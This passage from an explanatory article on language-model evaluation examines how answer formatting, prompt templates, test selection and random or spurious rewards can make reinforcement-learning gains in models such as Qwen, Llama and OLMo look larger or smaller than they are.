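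Yin and colleagues' test of Llama is especially informative because the model could already hold a conversation before the training began. Training on mathematics with a verifier barely changed its Arena-Hard score, from 26.0% to 27.2%, while chat training with the reward model raised it to 45.9%. The Qwen model had gained 38 points from the same mathematics training, but it started without chat training, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers ran to the length limit. After the mathematics training, only 3% did. Much of its improvement in conversation may have come from learning to finish an answer.

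### Scores that depend on the answer's form

A capable model can score poorly on a test because the grading software can't read its answers. Yin and colleagues' larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 32.9% on HumanEval before reinforcement learning, well below the smaller model's 58.5%. After training on mathematics, it scored 87.2%. The larger model was probably not that much worse at programming, and mathematics problems probably didn't teach it that much about code. On a second coding test, MBPP, its score before training rose from 9.8% to 43.1% when the researchers' software simply converted written codes for line breaks and tabs into real ones.

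Yin and colleagues checked whether format explained the 4-billion-parameter model's gains on MATH500. Before training, only 1.8% of its responses had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% with training. However, Yin and colleagues counted endless repetition and restated questions as reasoning errors, so some of that fall may reflect learning to answer properly. The check did not cover code.

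Li and colleagues show that changing only the template, the standard text placed around each question, can greatly change a model's score. A model trained on Knights-and-Knaves puzzles scored 3.0% on MBPP with one template, 51.8% with the template used in training and 64.4% with a third. An instruction-following model trained on the same puzzles scored 73.2% on MATH500 with its training template and 1.8% with another.

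Some apparent transfer in their main results may have the same cause. The base model solved 0.3% of a set of zebra puzzles before training and 31.2% after training on code, almost the same as the instruction-following version scored without reinforcement learning. Code training may have taught the base model how to present a readable answer rather than how to solve the puzzles. Knights-and-Knaves puzzles give better evidence of real transfer, because mathematics training also raised the instruction-following model's score on them, from 10.1% to 25.0%.

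Drops in score can also be misleading. In Hu and colleagues' study, the score of a model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score far higher than either figure, so the drop gives little information about the model's medical knowledge.

Developers sometimes reward format directly. Chen and colleagues gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, then added 1 for a valid tool call or subtracted 1 for a completely invalid one. A correct answer with a completely invalid call therefore earned 0, the same as a wrong answer with a valid call.

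### Which tests the researchers chose

Training a language model on mathematics can appear to improve or worsen its coding, depending on the test. After Li and colleagues trained the base model on a popular set of mathematics problems, its HumanEval score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% and its MBPP score fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests require short programs, but Li and colleagues included worked examples only in the MBPP prompts.

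The difficulty of the training problems also matters. Cheng and colleagues compared training on a full set of mathematics problems with training on mainly hard ones. The mainly hard set led to a higher score on AIME (21.7% compared with 15.8%) but a lower score on HumanEval (73.1% compared with 82.3%). Scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder coding test, were almost the same.

Tests with similar names may also measure different things. Two models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-7B and trained on mathematics scored about 1% on Cheng and colleagues' zebra puzzles. Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and their models solved around 20% of the zebra puzzles in their own test. The training data, puzzles, prompts and scoring rules differed.

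The range of subjects explains part of the contrast between *Reasoning Gym* and *Breaking Barriers*. Reasoning Gym's tasks all come from one library, and an algorithm can check every answer. Law and medicine are much further from mathematics and require facts that practice at algebra won't teach.

### Improvement from random rewards

A model can improve even when it is not rewarded for correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that Qwen2.5-Math models improved significantly on standard mathematics tests after training with random rewards. Rewarding format alone, or even incorrect answers, also raised scores. According to Cheng and colleagues, such effects are often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families.

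A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, but training on it can still change how likely a model is to produce each one. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that, when the algorithm clips large updates, training on random rewards mainly changes the model's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible outputs.

Lower entropy could raise a model's average score. Suppose a model answers one problem correctly in 60% of attempts. On another, it is right in 20% of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 50%, so its average is 40%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets the first problem right and the second wrong every time, for an average of 50%. The same change would lower the score of a model whose most common answers were usually wrong.

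*Spurious Rewards Paradox* offers another explanation, that the training leads Qwen to recall answers it had memorised. If so, the rise in its scores would overstate any improvement in reasoning.

A technique can also fail to transfer between training stages of the same model, even when the subject stays the same. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its earlier training, using artificially generated school mathematics problems. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later versions improved with correct rewards, and for still later versions, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

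A developer who tests a new reward only on Qwen could therefore credit it with gains that random rewards would also have produced. Training a copy of the model on random rewards would help to show how much of the gain depends on the new reward. None of Yin and colleagues' eight main training set-ups included such a run, so part of the gain in mathematics and code that all eight shared may have had little to do with what the reward measured.
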